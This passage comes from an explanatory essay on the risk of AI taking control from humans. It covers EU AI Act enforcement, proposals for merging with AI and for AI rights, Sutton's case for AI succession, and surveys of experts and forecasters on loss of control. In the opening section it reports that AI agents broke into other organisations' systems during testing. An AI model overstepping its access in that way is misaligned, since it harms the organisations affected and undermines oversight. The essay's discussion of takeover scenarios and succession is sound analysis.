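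The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since 2 August its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

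Those intrusions happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such tests. If they are right, Europe can punish a company for selling a dangerous model but not for losing control of one before it goes on sale. Someone who fears a takeover would most want the law to cover that earlier stage.

### Merging and succession

Other proposals would change who or what holds power. In the blog post *Machine Intelligence, Part 2* (2015), Altman called on governments to regulate superhuman AI, and wrote that the most optimistic long-term future seemed to be some kind of merger between humans and machines. In *The Merge* (2017), he argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. He thought the merger had already begun, because phones and social media guide much of what people do and feel,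 and that it could go as far as electrodes in the brain.

Merging humans with AI would remove the conflict only if the human part had real influence over decisions. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about ten bits a second, however much their senses take in. At that rate, an eight-hour day comes to 36 kilobytes, about the size of a long magazine article. Electrodes could carry a decision out of the brain faster but would not help the brain make it. As the machine part improved, the human part would contribute a smaller share, as has already happened to chess players who team up with computers. The company that supplied the machine part might also gain influence over its users' thoughts. General AI may arrive long before surgeons can safely connect millions of people to machines.

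By 2026 Altman was saying that people must not cede control to AI. The two positions are compatible if people direct the machines they merge with, but not if the machine makes most of the decisions while the person feels as if they had made them.

People could also share power with AI systems that remain separate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that a system people can delete at will has a reason to strike first, and that being able to earn and keep wealth would give it something to lose from a conflict. These rights could make a takeover less likely, but they would also let machines accumulate wealth that serves no person's wishes, which could speed up gradual disempowerment.

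Sutton goes furthest, arguing in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should embrace and prepare for being succeeded by AI rather than resist it. He has since given four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: humanity has no single authority that could hold everyone to one plan, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He compares AI systems to children, whose parents should give them good values but not try to run their lives.

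His last reason repeats the second species argument and has the same weakness, since ability does not always bring power and a system may not seek it. His first does not account for the nuclear case, in which countries without a common government still held back for decades. Even if succession were certain, people would have reason to care whether it came in ten years or a thousand, and what kind of successor they got. Parents also share most of their nature with their children, and usually keep their homes when the children grow up. Nobody knows whether an AI system would have experiences, or whether people would consider those experiences worth being replaced for.

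Aguirre leaves open the possibility of more independent AI later, but he wants humanity as a whole to decide, after it has learned how to build such systems safely. People who keep control can still choose to let AI succeed them later, but they may be unable to take control back once they give it away.

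## Surveys of experts and forecasters

How much people should sacrifice to slow AI down depends partly on how likely they are to lose control of it. Nobody can calculate that probability, so researchers have surveyed AI experts and people with good forecasting records.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, more than any earlier similar survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presented the first results, and a journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) followed in October 2025. The team wrote to everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It offered participants $50, and its invitation did not mention risk. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 15% responded.

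Some respondents estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Their median answer was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 19.4%, because some researchers gave very high figures. The team randomly assigned two similar questions to the other respondents. Nearly everyone answered the last question in the table.

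| Subject of the question | Number of answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

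Losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the first row should not have higher figures than the second. A gap this large between the two means would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a similar error, in which people rated a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

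In the last question, machines already outperform people at everything, which ought to make disaster more likely, yet its mean is the lowest. Researchers answered it by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so they also had to consider good outcomes. The survey is therefore sound evidence that many AI researchers took the danger seriously in 2023, but it does not support a precise figure.

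The 85% who did not respond may have held different views. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many unconcerned researchers never opened the survey. Among respondents, 51% answered 10% or more to the question about control. Among everyone invited, that share could be anywhere from about 8%, if all the nonrespondents would have answered less than 10%, to about 93%, if they would all have answered 10% or more.

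AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives good reasons to doubt that the bias was so extreme. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that speculation about the future distracts people from harm AI already does, such as discrimination. Many researchers seem to have similar priorities. In another survey, only 3% of researchers worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give a catastrophe a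 10% chance and still worry more about an existing problem.

AI Impacts also asked researchers whether at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. The median researcher gave less than an even chance to only one trait, taking action to gain power, which is the trait that arguments for expecting an AI takeover depend on most.

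These answers are three years old, and researchers' views on the pace of progress were already changing quickly at the time. The combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

### Specialists and superforecasters

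The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but neither changed the other's views much.

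Superforecasters have a better forecasting record than specialists in AI risk, but they earned it on questions that were resolved within a few years. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, years earlier than either group expected. The specialists know the technology better, but people who already think AI is dangerous may be more likely to specialize in its risks.

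*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also reported that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, but broadly agreed that AI at the time lacked the abilities needed for it.

The newest forecasts, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public surveyed in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

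Forecasts that assume general AI will arrive bear more directly on human dominance than forecasts that do not. Someone who gives a 5% chance of disaster may think that general AI is certain to arrive and has a 5% chance of causing one. Another person may give the same answer because they think general AI has only a 10% chance of arriving but a 50% chance of causing disaster if it does. Their answers match even though the second person thinks general AI would be ten times as likely to cause disaster.

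Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, since it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead people to act before a huge one. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Most citizens of those two countries would then lose power to other people rather than to AI.

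Readers can easily misunderstand what a panel has predicted. The institute had reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains that the panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would later say that this scenario came closest to what happened. If they all expected 23% of the panel to choose it whatever happened, the answer would be 23% even if nobody thought rapid progress likely. The institute corrected its report.

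Opinions can also go out of date within months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security professionals about loss of control and other subjects. The survey ended before the intrusions of 2026, which the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* says would surely have influenced the answers.

Some people inside AI companies give higher figures than the panel. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His statement about the lack of a plan is better evidence than his estimate, because he is in a position to know his company's plans, while the estimate is a judgement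 about the future like anyone else's.

### Where the two sides part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They broke each argument into premises about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two sides settled all the others.

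Claims about causes made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Current facts accounted for 19% of the root disagreements and values for 11%. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure.

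This helps explain why months of argument changed so few minds in the tournament. Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project in which small groups of opposing experts also talked for months and hardly converged. The two sides disagree mostly about how AI will develop, and neither can yet show the other what will happen.

The study also counted how many speakers used each argument. These are some of the most common, together with the two closest to the question of dominance:

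| Argument | Side | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals would displace people | Pessimistic | 12 |
| AI that improves itself would escape human control | Pessimistic | 10 |
| A large gap in intelligence would make AI uncontrollable | Pessimistic | 4 |
| There is no credible path to superintelligence soon | Optimistic | 10 |
| The danger is human misuse, not AI acting by itself | Optimistic | 8 |
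| AI did not evolve, so it has no drive to dominate | Optimistic | 5 |

Only four speakers relied on the intelligence gap itself, the argument most like the second species argument. Three times as many added that the machine's goals would conflict with human welfare. Most of the pessimists in this group therefore did not think greater ability alone would end human dominance.

The counts cover guests whom one podcast host chose, so they do not show how common each argument is among experts. The sorting also depended on language models. Two reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only whether each matched the speaker's reasoning, not how the models later grouped and compared the arguments.

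### How far opinion counts as evidence

AI Impacts lists expert opinion as one of its ten arguments that AI is an existential risk. It also gives the main objection to this argument, which is that it knows of no group that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

Such a group also could not easily prove its skill. This century will happen only once, but suppose it could be repeated thirty times. If the chance of extinction is 3% each time, as the AI specialists thought, people would have a 40% chance of surviving all thirty. If it is 0.38%, they would have an 89% chance. Even thirty centuries without extinction would therefore be consistent with either forecast.

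People also find it hard to express very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered with odds after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Those respondents were college graduates, and Grace and colleagues think the effect might be smaller among AI researchers because of their expertise and training in mathematics.

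The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. At a public event at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. People who attend a talk on existential risk are probably more worried than most, though AI had also advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

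Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers. When asked to choose among four possible causes, the models chose loss of control in 88% of their answers. But the models had learned from many of the same texts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. They were probably repeating human estimates, so their answers add much less evidence than those of 241 independent experts would.

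Even accurate answers to these questions would not give the probability that humans lose their dominance. AI Impacts combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and respondents may disagree about what counts as disempowerment. Someone who expects a 2% chance of extinction and a 30% chance that people will peacefully hand power to machines might answer 2% or 32%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counted only deaths, so a panellist who was certain that people would live long, comfortable lives under machine rule could have put the risk of catastrophe at zero.
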